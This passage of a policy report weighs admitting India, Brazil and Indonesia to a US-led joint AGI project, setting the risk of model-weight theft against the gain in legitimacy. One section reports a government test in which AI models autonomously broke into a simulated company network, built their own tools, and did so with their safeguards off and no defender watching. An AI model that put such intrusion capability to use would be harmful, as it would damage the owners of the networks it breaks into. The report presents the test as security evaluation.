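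A joint project under government control could therefore start with a lower developer risk than today's companies have, but some risk would remain. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a project run by the US government alone and recommends that it prepare a detailed response in case its weights are stolen.

### The theft at Google

The best-documented theft from a leading AI developer happened inside the United States. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than two thousand confidential pages to a personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together to train a model. Over the same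 period Ding secretly discussed a senior job with one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended to benefit China's government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to one year in prison minus a day and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former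 Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

After the August ruling, the Ding case is evidence of how little skill such a theft required, not that Chinese intelligence ran an agent inside Google. The judge called Ding's efforts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet they went on for about eleven months. A trained officer with the same access would probably have taken more and left fewer traces. Ding took research secrets, not model weights, and needed no foreign partner to reach them. Keeping Brazil or India out of a joint project would do nothing to prevent a similar theft at its main American site.

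### AI systems that break into networks

AI systems are also making network attacks easier. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI took five months to design, build and secure the network, and worked with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, it contained no deliberate weakness for a model to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in without human help every time they completed a run.

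Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. The models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

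The test conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A site built to SL4 or SL5 would have people watching for intruders and strict limits on outgoing data, so the test does not measure the chance of weights being stolen from a joint project. It does suggest that a network can follow many good security practices and still fall to a cheap automated attack if nobody is defending it.

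This raises the risk for both founders and candidates. In the last row of the earlier table, the risk added by full access rises from 8.4 points to 11.1. A well-configured network in Germany may also have less of an advantage over an ordinary one in Indonesia if neither can stop such an attack unaided. The advantage would then depend more on how quickly staff notice an intruder, and Indonesia's record on that is poor. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, which may offset some of the increase in risk.

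### What a stolen model is worth

Stealing a model's weights saves a rival developer roughly the time it would need to catch up. If a Chinese developer could build an equally good model within seven months, a theft would save it about seven months and the cost of training. The benefit shrinks as the project trains newer models, unless the thief can steal those too.

In recent tests, that lead was several months in hacking, one of the abilities with the most military value. The tests cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and use, and the strongest of these are Chinese. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier on AISI's cyber tests. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the gap has since narrowed, to about four months on some tests and seven on a simulated 32-step network attack. On that attack, the Chinese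 model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's older Opus 4.5, while the best closed models nearly completed it.

The true lead could be longer than AISI's tests show, because they leave out models that American companies have built but not released, which are the ones a thief would want. AISI also warns that its results can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in closed ones. It thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune them for the tests, which would make the lead slightly shorter. A joint project that pooled its members' money and chips might also build a lead of two years, and it would then lose much more from a theft than a company does today.

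A shortage of computing power would limit what a thief could do with a stolen model. Belfield projected in 2024 that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of advanced AI chips and five gigawatts of power. A thief without that much computing power would struggle to train a successor as quickly as the project could. Even a smaller shortage could make it hard to offer the stolen model to hundreds of millions of users.

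Running fewer copies is much easier. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of sixteen 80-gigabyte chips, so 16,000 of them could run a thousand copies. That might be enough for a hacking campaign or a weapons laboratory. A chip shortage would therefore reduce a stolen model's commercial value much more than its military value.

Some of the harm from a theft does not depend on the lead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push companies to release models safely. They could remove the safeguards or pass copies to others. If the stolen model was good at hacking, China could use it to hack the project's other members, so one theft could make the next more likely.

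### When to admit a member

The founders should admit a candidate when the added probability of a loss, multiplied by the size of the loss, is smaller than the gain from admitting it:

added probability × loss < gain

The gain from admission is mostly legitimacy, along with whatever money, engineers and electricity the candidate brings. The founders have to measure this gain, the added risk of theft and the loss from a theft over the same period, with the gain and loss in the same units. That is difficult because there is no agreed way to value a month's lead over China or the consent of 1.4 billion Indians. The founders can avoid valuing each one separately by estimating only the ratio of the gain to the loss. A founder who thinks the gain is a twentieth of the loss should accept up to five percentage points of added risk.

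An invented example shows how much the answer depends on the lead. Suppose each month of lead is worth 10 units, a thief short of chips captures 40% of that value, and misuse of the stolen model adds 12 units of damage. A theft that erased a seven-month lead would do 40 units of damage, and one that erased a two-year lead would do 108. The added risks, 8.4 points for full access and 0.4 for limited access, come from the first example.

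| Invented lead | Loss from a theft | Gain needed for full access | Gain needed for limited access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 40 units | 3.4 units | 0.2 units |
| 24 months | 108 units | 9.1 units | 0.5 units |

If full admission of all three candidates brought a gain of 5 units a year, the founders could justify it with a seven-month lead but not with a two-year one. They could justify limited access with either lead, even if the candidates' governments saw it as a lesser form of membership and the gain was therefore only 4 units.

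An option can pass the test and still not be the best one. With the seven-month lead, full access has a net benefit of 1.6 units and limited access has 3.8. Full access would be the better option only if it brought at least 3.2 units more legitimacy than limited access.

The founders should also apply the rule to each candidate separately. With the two-year lead, the security loss from admitting all three with full access is 9.1 units, but only 3.2 from admitting one. An unusually valuable or secure candidate could pass even if the group did not. The founders would have to calculate this before granting access, and allow for the lead growing later.

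## What legitimacy admission would bring

Admitting India, Brazil and Indonesia would raise the share of the world's population living in the joint project's member countries from about 9% to 33%. The other gains in legitimacy are much harder to estimate. In one large survey experiment, telling people that all countries had an equal say made them only slightly more confident in international organisations. Supporters also expect practical benefits, such as less theft and greater willingness to comply with a slowdown in AI development, but they base these expectations mostly on reasoning and on precedents from other fields.

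### The right to make rules for others

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two meanings of legitimacy. An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, including by making rules and penalising violations. It has sociological, or perceived, legitimacy if people widely believe it has this right, so a project could have either kind without the other.

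The joint project would need legitimacy because its rules would affect countries outside it. Under Forethought's plan, members would ban frontier training outside the project, and countries that kept training frontier models would lose AI-related trade. An Indian company planning a very large model could face a rule India had no part in making.

Buchanan and Keohane presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless democratic states that respect their citizens' rights keep consenting to it, though not necessarily unanimously. The institution should also avoid persistent violations of basic human rights, live up to its own procedures and goals, and provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed. Security affects the last of these conditions, because if admitting a member made theft much more likely, the project would be worse at preventing misuse and would have a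 weaker claim to rule.

The nine founders are all democracies, so their consent would give the project considerable legitimacy. But democratic governments answer to their own voters, and Buchanan and Keohane warn that relying on the consent of mostly rich democracies may work against the world's poorest people. Their example is the World Bank, which is highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. This is a good normative argument for admitting three poorer countries with competitive elections.

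Global South states' consent would carry less weight if they had no real choice. Buchanan and Keohane make this point about weak states, which would suffer heavily if they stayed out of the World Trade Organization. Forethought's plan is somewhat gentler, because a country that declined to join could still receive some benefits if it agreed not to train frontier models. Brazil would therefore have an alternative to joining, though not a very attractive one.

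Admission would also not solve the problem of secrecy. Buchanan and Keohane presume an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it. The project could not publish its training methods, but it could publish its rules, its reasons for major decisions and some of its safety results. Adding an Indian board member would not substitute for publishing this information.

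The standard for legitimacy is deliberately less demanding than justice, and it doesn't require a global democracy. MacAskill concedes that the founding group is unjust to most of the world, but that doesn't settle whether the project would be legitimate. Admitting the candidates would strengthen its claim to legitimacy, though it could meet the standard without them.

### How much participation changes trust

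Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, tested what makes people trust these organisations. Between September and November 2016, the polling company YouGov interviewed 5,721 people online, nearly 1,600 of them in Germany and just under 1,400 in each of the Philippines, South Africa and the United States.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of six treatment groups or a control group. People in the treatment groups read one favourable sentence about an organisation, for example that "all countries have an equal say" in United Nations decisions on military conflicts, then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. The control group gave a rating without reading anything. There were three rounds, on the UN and military conflict, the UN and climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).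 The table gives the average rise in confidence compared with the control group across all rounds.

| What people read about the organisation | Rise in confidence (points out of 10) |
|---|---|
| It strengthens democracy in affected countries | 0.528 |
| It responds on time | 0.460 |
| It meets in public | 0.425 |
| Its actions benefit everyone equally | 0.383 |
| Its actions are effective | 0.368 |
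| All countries have an equal say | 0.256 |

Of the six sentences, the one on an equal say had the smallest effect, about a quarter of a point. The published statistics imply a 95% range of roughly 0.05 to 0.46, which overlaps the range for every other sentence, so the order in the table is uncertain. Within single rounds, Dellmuth and colleagues found rises of 0.199 for the IMF, 0.164 for the UN on conflict and 0.075 for the UN on climate. None of these was statistically significant, partly because each round had fewer answers to compare. The round on conflict is the closest to a project with military uses.

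The experiment could understate the effect, because people read the sentence only once, while a real institution would be in the news for years. The researchers note that people usually respond more to bad news than to good, so reports that the project had shut India out might reduce trust more than reports of its admission would raise it. The experiment could also overstate the effect, because an equal say for all countries is far more than three extra seats in a project that the United States dominates. Dellmuth and colleagues cite earlier research by Tana Johnson, who found that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states a special say.

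Newer evidence is specifically about AI and covers two of the candidates. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, public or private control, and national or international authority.

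Brazilians and Indians preferred international regulation, as did Germans, Britons and South Africans. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Across all seven countries, the preference for international regulation was small, about a quarter the size of the 12-point preference for safety over innovation. The proposals did not differ in which countries took part, and they were about regulating AI, not building it. The results suggest that Indians and Brazilians would welcome an international approach, but they can't show how much legitimacy admitting India would add.

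Exclusion may not provoke much public anger either. *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* (2024) reports experiments with around 42,000 people in 17 countries, most of whom did not see global governance as highly undemocratic. Governments that feel excluded may care much more than their citizens.

### From 9% of the world's people to a third

Population is a crude measure of representation, but it can at least be counted. These are UN estimates for 2025, in millions. The founders, in order of size, are the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and New Zealand:

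347 + 123 + 84 + 70 + 52 + 40 + 27 + 18 + 5 = 766

India, Indonesia and Brazil add:

1,464 + 286 + 213 = 1,963

The world has about 8,232 million people, which gives these shares:

| Membership | People (millions) | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| Nine founders | 766 | 9.3% |
| Founders and India | 2,230 | 27.1% |
| Founders, Brazil and Indonesia | 1,265 | 15.4% |
| Founders and all three | 2,729 | 33.2% |

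Admitting India, Brazil and Indonesia would increase the share of humanity represented in the project, and India accounts for three-quarters of that increase. India is also the only one of the three in both BRICS and the SCO, so a rule excluding states that belong to both would give up most of the gain. Admitting only Brazil and Indonesia would leave about 85% of humanity outside the project.

However, a seat in the project would not guarantee a state votes in proportion to its population. The United States has about 4% of the world's people but would hold 52% of the votes in Forethought's plan.

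### Whether Belfield's ranking extends to more members

Belfield ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, second for security and last for feasibility. It also ranks first on four other criteria, including safety and peacefulness. Belfield calls a process legitimate if people can and do widely accept it as fair, appropriate or right, and if it spreads the benefits of advanced AI broadly. This definition combines normative and perceived legitimacy and adds a test of results.

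The ranking includes no project with wider membership, so it cannot show whether each further member would make the project more legitimate and less secure. But Belfield expects an allied project to face fewer complaints about legitimacy if several democratically accountable governments form it. That reasoning also applies to India, Brazil and Indonesia, although critics question how well some of them, especially India, protect minorities and the press.

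How much legitimacy three more members would add depends on what one values. If the main worry is that one country will control the world's most powerful technology, most of the gain comes from admitting the first few partners with real power, and three more add little. If the worry is that most people have no voice, the three add much more than the earlier partners did. The other eight founders add about five percentage points of world population to the United States' share, and the next three add 24.

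Security is less likely to follow the pattern, because it depends on what the new members can access. Even in Belfield's allied project, the computing clusters would be in the United States and American agencies would run their security. In the earlier invented example, limiting the three newcomers' access cut the yearly risk they added from 8.4 percentage points to 0.4. A wider project could therefore be more representative than Belfield's and nearly as secure.

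Belfield also argues that allies make a project less frightening to its rivals, since an American president would struggle to persuade those allies in secret to support a surprise attack. Admitting Brazil might reassure Beijing more than admitting one more close ally would, because Beijing has less reason to see Brazil as hostile. Admitting India, China's rival, would probably reassure Beijing less.

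### Theft, racing and hosting rivals

MacAskill argues in the Forethought note that countries outside the project should actively benefit from it, especially those that could steal its weights or cut corners on safety to catch up. A country that benefits from the project has less to gain from espionage, racing or brinkmanship. This reasoning is sound but applies best to countries that are likely to steal. China and Russia are the main suspects, and admitting India would give neither of them a share of the benefits. China's motive would weaken only if China itself benefited. MacAskill allows for this by proposing to invite China to join and to offer benefits to any country that stops frontier training.

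The earlier example shows how much work this argument would have to do. The developer's yearly risk there was 20%, and each newcomer's with full access was 4%. For three newcomers with full access to leave the project's total risk unchanged, their admission would have to cut the developer's chance to x, where:

(1 − x) × 0.96³ = 0.80, so x = 9.6%

Admission would have to halve the developer's risk, which is implausible if most of that risk comes from China and Russia. With limited access, by the same calculation, the risk would have to fall only from 20% to 19.5%, which a modest drop in spying by the newcomers themselves might achieve.

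Sharing benefits does not reliably stop friendly states from spying. Israel received large amounts of American aid and intelligence in the 1980s, yet it ran Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst who passed it thousands of secret documents before his arrest in 1985. India might join the project and still want the training methods for its own companies, and membership would put more of its people in a position to learn them.

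The evidence on racing is a little better. Britain contributed scientists to the Manhattan Project, but in 1946 the US Congress passed a law that cut off nuclear cooperation. Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested one in 1952. It might have done so anyway, as a great power used to having the best weapons, but the law gave supporters of a British bomb a strong argument. Of the three candidates, only India looks likely to attempt a frontier model within a few years, so any effect on racing would come mostly from India.

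An excluded state could also provide land and electricity for a rival's data centres. Belfield warns of a "compute haven", a country that hosts large AI data centres without regulating them. Brazil already attracts Chinese investors. In December 2025 TikTok, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, announced a very large data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará. Storing videos there poses no threat to the project, but a country that can host those servers could also host a rival's training run. Brazil could promise to refuse such requests as a condition of membership, but it is uncertain whether it would keep that promise if it received an attractive Chinese offer.

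### The pull of a Chinese-led alternative

Supporters of admission also hope to keep the candidates from aligning with China. Dellmuth and colleagues note that an organisation with little popular legitimacy may struggle to keep its role when others compete with it. Brazil and Indonesia have already signed up to WAICO, China's open-membership AI body, so in their case supporters hope a seat in the joint project would make WAICO matter less.

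India reportedly joined Pax Silica before staying out of WAICO, which gives some support to the idea that joining the first makes a state less likely to join the second. But India had reasons to distrust a Chinese body long before Pax Silica existed, and Kazakhstan joined both, so these two cases are weak evidence either way.

Development finance has a longer record. In 2010 the members of the IMF agreed to give emerging economies a larger share of votes, but the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015. Meanwhile, the BRICS countries agreed to create their own development bank, and China launched the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. India, Indonesia and Brazil all joined the Chinese-led bank, as did Britain and Germany, and none of them left the IMF.

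Frustration over votes probably helped the new banks find members, though China would have wanted its own bank anyway. The more useful lesson is that governments like to belong to both the old banks and the new ones. Admission might make Brazil less dependent on Chinese AI, but the founders should expect it to stay in WAICO and BRICS.

### Obeying a slowdown

If the project's leaders decided to delay training the next model for a year because it was too dangerous, they would want other countries to stop as well. People who accept an institution's right to rule have a reason to follow decisions they dislike. Buchanan and Keohane compare this to obeying the rules of a club one has agreed to join, whatever one thinks of a particular rule. A government that helped make the decision would also find it harder to call the delay an American trick.

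The idea that perceived legitimacy makes governments comply is mostly an assumption. Dellmuth and colleagues begin with this assumption but measure only confidence in international organisations. Researchers have studied why people trust these organisations far more than they have studied whether that trust changes what states do.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer, is an encouraging case. China and India stayed out at first, objecting that poorer countries would pay for a problem the rich had caused. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to help poorer countries comply, run by a committee with equal numbers of seats for richer and poorer states. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. A say in running the fund was only part of the bargain, because the treaty also offered money and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.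 *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credits part of the treaty's success to its clearly defined scope.

A slowdown of frontier AI, by contrast, would depend mainly on the few countries able to train frontier models, above all the United States and China. Brazil and Indonesia could help by refusing to host projects trying to evade it, but their compliance would do little if China did not slow down. India's compliance may matter more as its AI industry grows, but its public could be harder to persuade. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Indians preferred safety to innovation by a smaller margin than Britons, Germans or Americans did.

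### What India, Brazil and Indonesia have asked for

No government has been invited to join such a project, so their wishes have to be inferred from what their leaders want from AI in general. The leaders of all three endorsed the 2025 BRICS statement that warned against concentrating artificial general intelligence in a few hands, but their own priorities differ.

Brazil has put the most emphasis on being included in decisions. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the UN General Assembly in September 2024 that AI needed intergovernmental governance in which every state had a seat. A twelve-member project would not meet that demand, even if Brazil were a member. Lula might still accept membership, but he would risk appearing to have settled for Brazil's inclusion after calling for every state to be included.

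India talks more about access. Narendra Modi, who co-chaired the Paris AI summit in February 2025, said there that governance should also ensure access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. The joint project could offer much of this without giving India any secrets. But India also wants to build its own models, and Forethought's ban on frontier training outside the project would keep those models below the frontier. India could find that harder to accept than having no access to the weights.

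Indonesia's stated aims are the most practical. Its draft national AI roadmap of August 2025 sought foreign investment and proposed a state-backed AI fund. Data centres and training places might therefore win more goodwill in Jakarta than a vote. Dellmuth and colleagues' figures weakly support this, since telling people that everyone benefited equally raised confidence more than telling them that all countries had an equal say.

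### Objections to relying on the gain

Critics could reply that three large states would speak only for themselves. Africa, with almost a fifth of the world's people, would have no member. India's and Brazil's neighbours have resisted treating them as regional representatives. Pakistan, Argentina and Mexico joined a group that opposed the two countries when they campaigned with Germany and Japan for permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

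The population figures count only the members' own citizens, so they hold even if India does not speak for Pakistan. The objection is still a good reason to avoid describing the three as the voice of the Global South, and perhaps to add a seat for a regional body, as the G20 did when it admitted the African Union in 2023 under India's chairmanship.

A more damaging complaint is that a seat without power may not persuade anyone of the project's legitimacy. Under Forethought's rules, the United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing weights or deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders would hold 67% of the votes between them, just enough to meet the first requirement without other members if they all agreed. The eight smaller founders would share 15%, or just under 2% each on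 average, so if one dissented, the rest would usually fall short and India's vote would start to matter. This assumes that states buy all the remaining equity, because companies' shares carry no votes.

Belfield thinks the allies are unlikely to get even that much formal power and expects Washington to consult them and then decide. They could still object or withdraw, which gives them some influence if the project needs their chips or money. India has a record of rejecting arrangements that it thinks make it a second-class member. It refused to sign the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep nuclear weapons and denied them to everyone else, and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

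Others worry that admitting members of a rival grouping would cause division. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says countries tend to split between Global North and Global South over AI resolutions at the United Nations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a halt led by the United States and China, argues that an agreement with few parties can respond and adapt best.

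The voting rules that make India's seat weak also limit this danger, because the United States could still settle routine matters alone. Major decisions might take longer, and a delay could be harmful if the project had to act on a dangerous model within days. But excluded candidates would probably pursue the disagreement at the United Nations or in WAICO, where the founders would have less influence over the outcome.

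## How the United States has treated partners with rival ties

The United States has decided several times how much sensitive technology to share with a partner that also deals with China or Russia. Four of those decisions are relevant to a joint AI project: a 2025 rule on exporting AI chips and model weights, the sale of chips to the United Arab Emirates, the response to India's purchase of a Russian air-defence system, and Turkey's removal from the F-35 fighter programme for buying the same system. BRICS or SCO membership does not appear to have decided any of them. The Emirates and India gained access largely because Washington wanted something from them.

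### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before the Biden administration left office in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) describes the rule as the first export control on AI models. It covered the closed (unpublished) weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations. That much training would take about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips three months at 40% of their top speed.

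An exporter would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. BIS would have presumed approval for eighteen allies and partners and denial for everyone else. The eighteen included all eight states that would found a project with the United States under Forethought's plan. India, Brazil and Indonesia were not among the eighteen, so an Indian company asking for weights would have faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese one.

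The rule was more generous with chips. BIS would refuse them to arms-embargoed states such as China and Russia, but it put the three candidates in a large middle group. Each country in that group had an allowance for 2025 to 2027 equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, after which BIS would presume denial. National Law Review pointed out that India had the same allowance as the Solomon Islands. Companies that passed a security review could get their own allowances, rising by 2027 to the equivalent of roughly 320,000 H100s per company in each country.

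BIS stated its criteria only in general terms. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes the aim as supplying destinations that "do not raise national security or foreign policy concerns". According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS also wanted the largest chip clusters in places with a relatively low risk of diversion (passing goods on to someone the exporter did not approve) or misuse.

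BRICS membership alone cannot explain the list, because the middle group also included the NATO members Poland, Portugal and Greece, as well as Israel, Switzerland and Singapore. But no BRICS member was among the eighteen, so officials may have counted membership against a country without saying so.

The rule on weights depended more on who owned a data centre than on where it stood. An exception in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), as archived by AGORA, let a company headquartered in the United States or one of the eighteen hold controlled weights almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, if the site met certain security conditions. Microsoft could have stored a frontier model near Mumbai without a licence, but an Indian company next door would have needed one. An Indian engineer with a permanent job at an American developer could also have worked with the weights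 without a licence. The new control did not cover unpublished training methods.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, just as companies were due to start complying. In its press release, BIS objected to the rule's burdens on American companies and its damage to relations with dozens of countries placed in a second tier. A membership scheme for the joint project that ranks states by trustworthiness would invite the same resentment.

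The law firm Miller & Chevalier wrote in mid-2026 that BIS had still not removed the withdrawn rule from the Code of Federal Regulations but was not enforcing it. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release announcing the withdrawal was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. Pillsbury, another law firm, advises exporters of chips and weights to keep checking whether the withdrawn rule covers them, partly because the government has five years to bring a case.

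In practice, the candidates now face few country-wide limits. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS enforces the licence requirement for the most advanced chips only for certain groups of countries and for companies whose parent is in an arms-embargoed state or Macau. Those groups include China, Russia and much of the Middle East, but not India, Brazil or Indonesia. An American developer can probably also store closed weights in Mumbai or São Paulo without a licence, unless a separate ban applies to the user or use. The founders of a joint project therefore could not rely on export law to keep weights out of a member state and would have to write their own rule.

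### The United Arab Emirates and its chips

American officials were worried about the Emirates' business with China before the country joined BRICS in January 2024. In December 2021 the Emirates suspended talks on buying F-35 fighters, partly because of American conditions that included limits on Huawei's role in its mobile network. American officials later worried mainly about G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

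G42 gave up most of these links within a few months. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. It then sold its Chinese shareholdings, including a stake in ByteDance. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. The companies also signed a binding agreement on security and responsible use, developed with the American and Emirati governments, and G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. None of the published conditions required the Emirates to leave BRICS, which it had joined three months earlier.

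The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that, according to American intelligence from 2022, G42 had supplied Huawei with technology that China's military used to extend the range of air-to-air missiles. The intelligence is not public. If the report is right, the damage came through an ordinary business relationship, before the Emirates joined BRICS. The case suggests that removing a rival's equipment comes too late to protect what a company has already shared. It is not evidence that Microsoft's conditions failed, because G42 had not yet accepted them.

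Washington went ahead with AI chip exports to the United Arab Emirates. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with a first phase of one gigawatt and G42 leading the consortium. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) reports that a preliminary 2025 agreement would let the Emirates import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Licences for G42 remained contentious, in part because the company might serve Chinese customers.

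In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of NATO members and other close allies and gets the widest exemptions from licensing. According to Freifeld, the UAE is the only member of the group outside the multilateral export control regimes. Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Other Emirati companies still need a licence or individual approval. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects press reports that described controlled goods in general as licence-free.

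G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their approval. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that G42 plans to become American, with mostly American investors. Under both this condition and the Diffusion Rule's exception for model weights, American ownership counts for more than location. American ownership would give Washington more legal control over G42, but it would not change who guards the buildings or which foreign intelligence services try to recruit the staff.

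Security was only one of the reasons BIS gave. Its rule in the Federal Register cites the Emirates' help in the war against Iran, more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States, and the country's importance as a trading hub. It also cites Emirati export controls and the presence of an American export control officer who works with local authorities. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the Emirates reaffirmed a promise to match their AI investments at home with investments in American data centres.

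Critics doubted that these were good reasons to trust the Emirates with a data centre. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that being a great partner on Iran did not prove that the country could keep one secure. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed to reports of technology reaching China, and to a 49% stake that Tahnoon had secretly bought in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The White House denied any conflict of interest. Sobolik's objection is more useful for a joint project, because a government's help in a war is evidence of its loyalty but little evidence that it can catch spies.

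A standing approval also removes officials' chance to refuse the next shipment if they learn something worrying. They can still revoke an approval or enforce bans on particular users, but they have to do so on their own initiative. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new arrangement leaves no room for debate within the administration.

Little of the campus was running by the autumn of 2026. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported in late October that the first 200 megawatts of the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster, a fifth of its capacity, should start operating before the end of the year. Combs's *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (2026) reported that Nvidia said that month that the war had not changed its plans in the region. Essaid's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026)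 still described American policy as uncertain in late November. The site is too new to have a security record. If OpenAI serves its closed models from there, it will have to keep copies of their weights in a BRICS state, and the campus will become the nearest thing to a test of hosting weights in one.

### India, the S-400 and Pax Silica

In October 2018, India signed a contract worth about $5.4 billion for five units of the S-400, a Russian system of long-range radars and anti-aircraft missiles. It received the first unit in late 2021. The Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act of 2017 requires the US president to impose sanctions for significant purchases from Russia's arms industry. Washington used the law against China's military procurement department in 2018, partly over the S-400, and against Turkey's in 2020. It did not sanction India or grant it a formal waiver. The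 House of Representatives voted in 2022 to urge a waiver for India, citing the need to deter China, but the provision did not become law.

The United States was giving India better access at the time. It had named India a Major Defense Partner in 2016, and in August 2018 it moved India into Country Group A:5. That move came a year after India became a full SCO member and two months before the missile contract. Emirati officials lobbying for their own upgrade pointed to India as the example to follow, according to The Jerusalem Post.

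The United States has been selective in punishing India for its ties to Russia. In August 2025 Donald Trump added a 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. Six months later India joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, even though it had bought the S-400 air defence system from Russia. News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026) reports the signing in New Delhi on 20 February.

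India has also signed a series of agreements on military information and technology. Each is quite narrow, and none gives general permission to share secrets.

| Text | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Military information agreement, 2002 | Rules for protecting classified military information that one side sends the other | Any duty to send it |
| Communications agreement, 2018 | American encrypted equipment for Indian aircraft and ships | Civilian technology |
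| Industrial security annex, 2019 | A way for American arms companies to share classified information with private Indian firms | Work outside defence |
| Geospatial agreement, 2020 | Maps, charts and satellite data | Other intelligence |
| Pax Silica Declaration, signed February 2026 | Intentions to cooperate on supply chains and protect sensitive technology | Weights, research secrets and security clearances |
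| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Shared definitions of what to protect and five proposed working groups | Weights, research secrets and security clearances |

The San Francisco Declaration comes closest to addressing the joint project's concerns. India signed it on 15 November 2026 with the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), it defines sensitive technologies to include software and knowledge whose theft could give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage. Frontier model weights would fit that definition. The signatories also call for stronger enforcement of each country's own rules protecting these technologies, and one of the working groups would deal with security and resilience.

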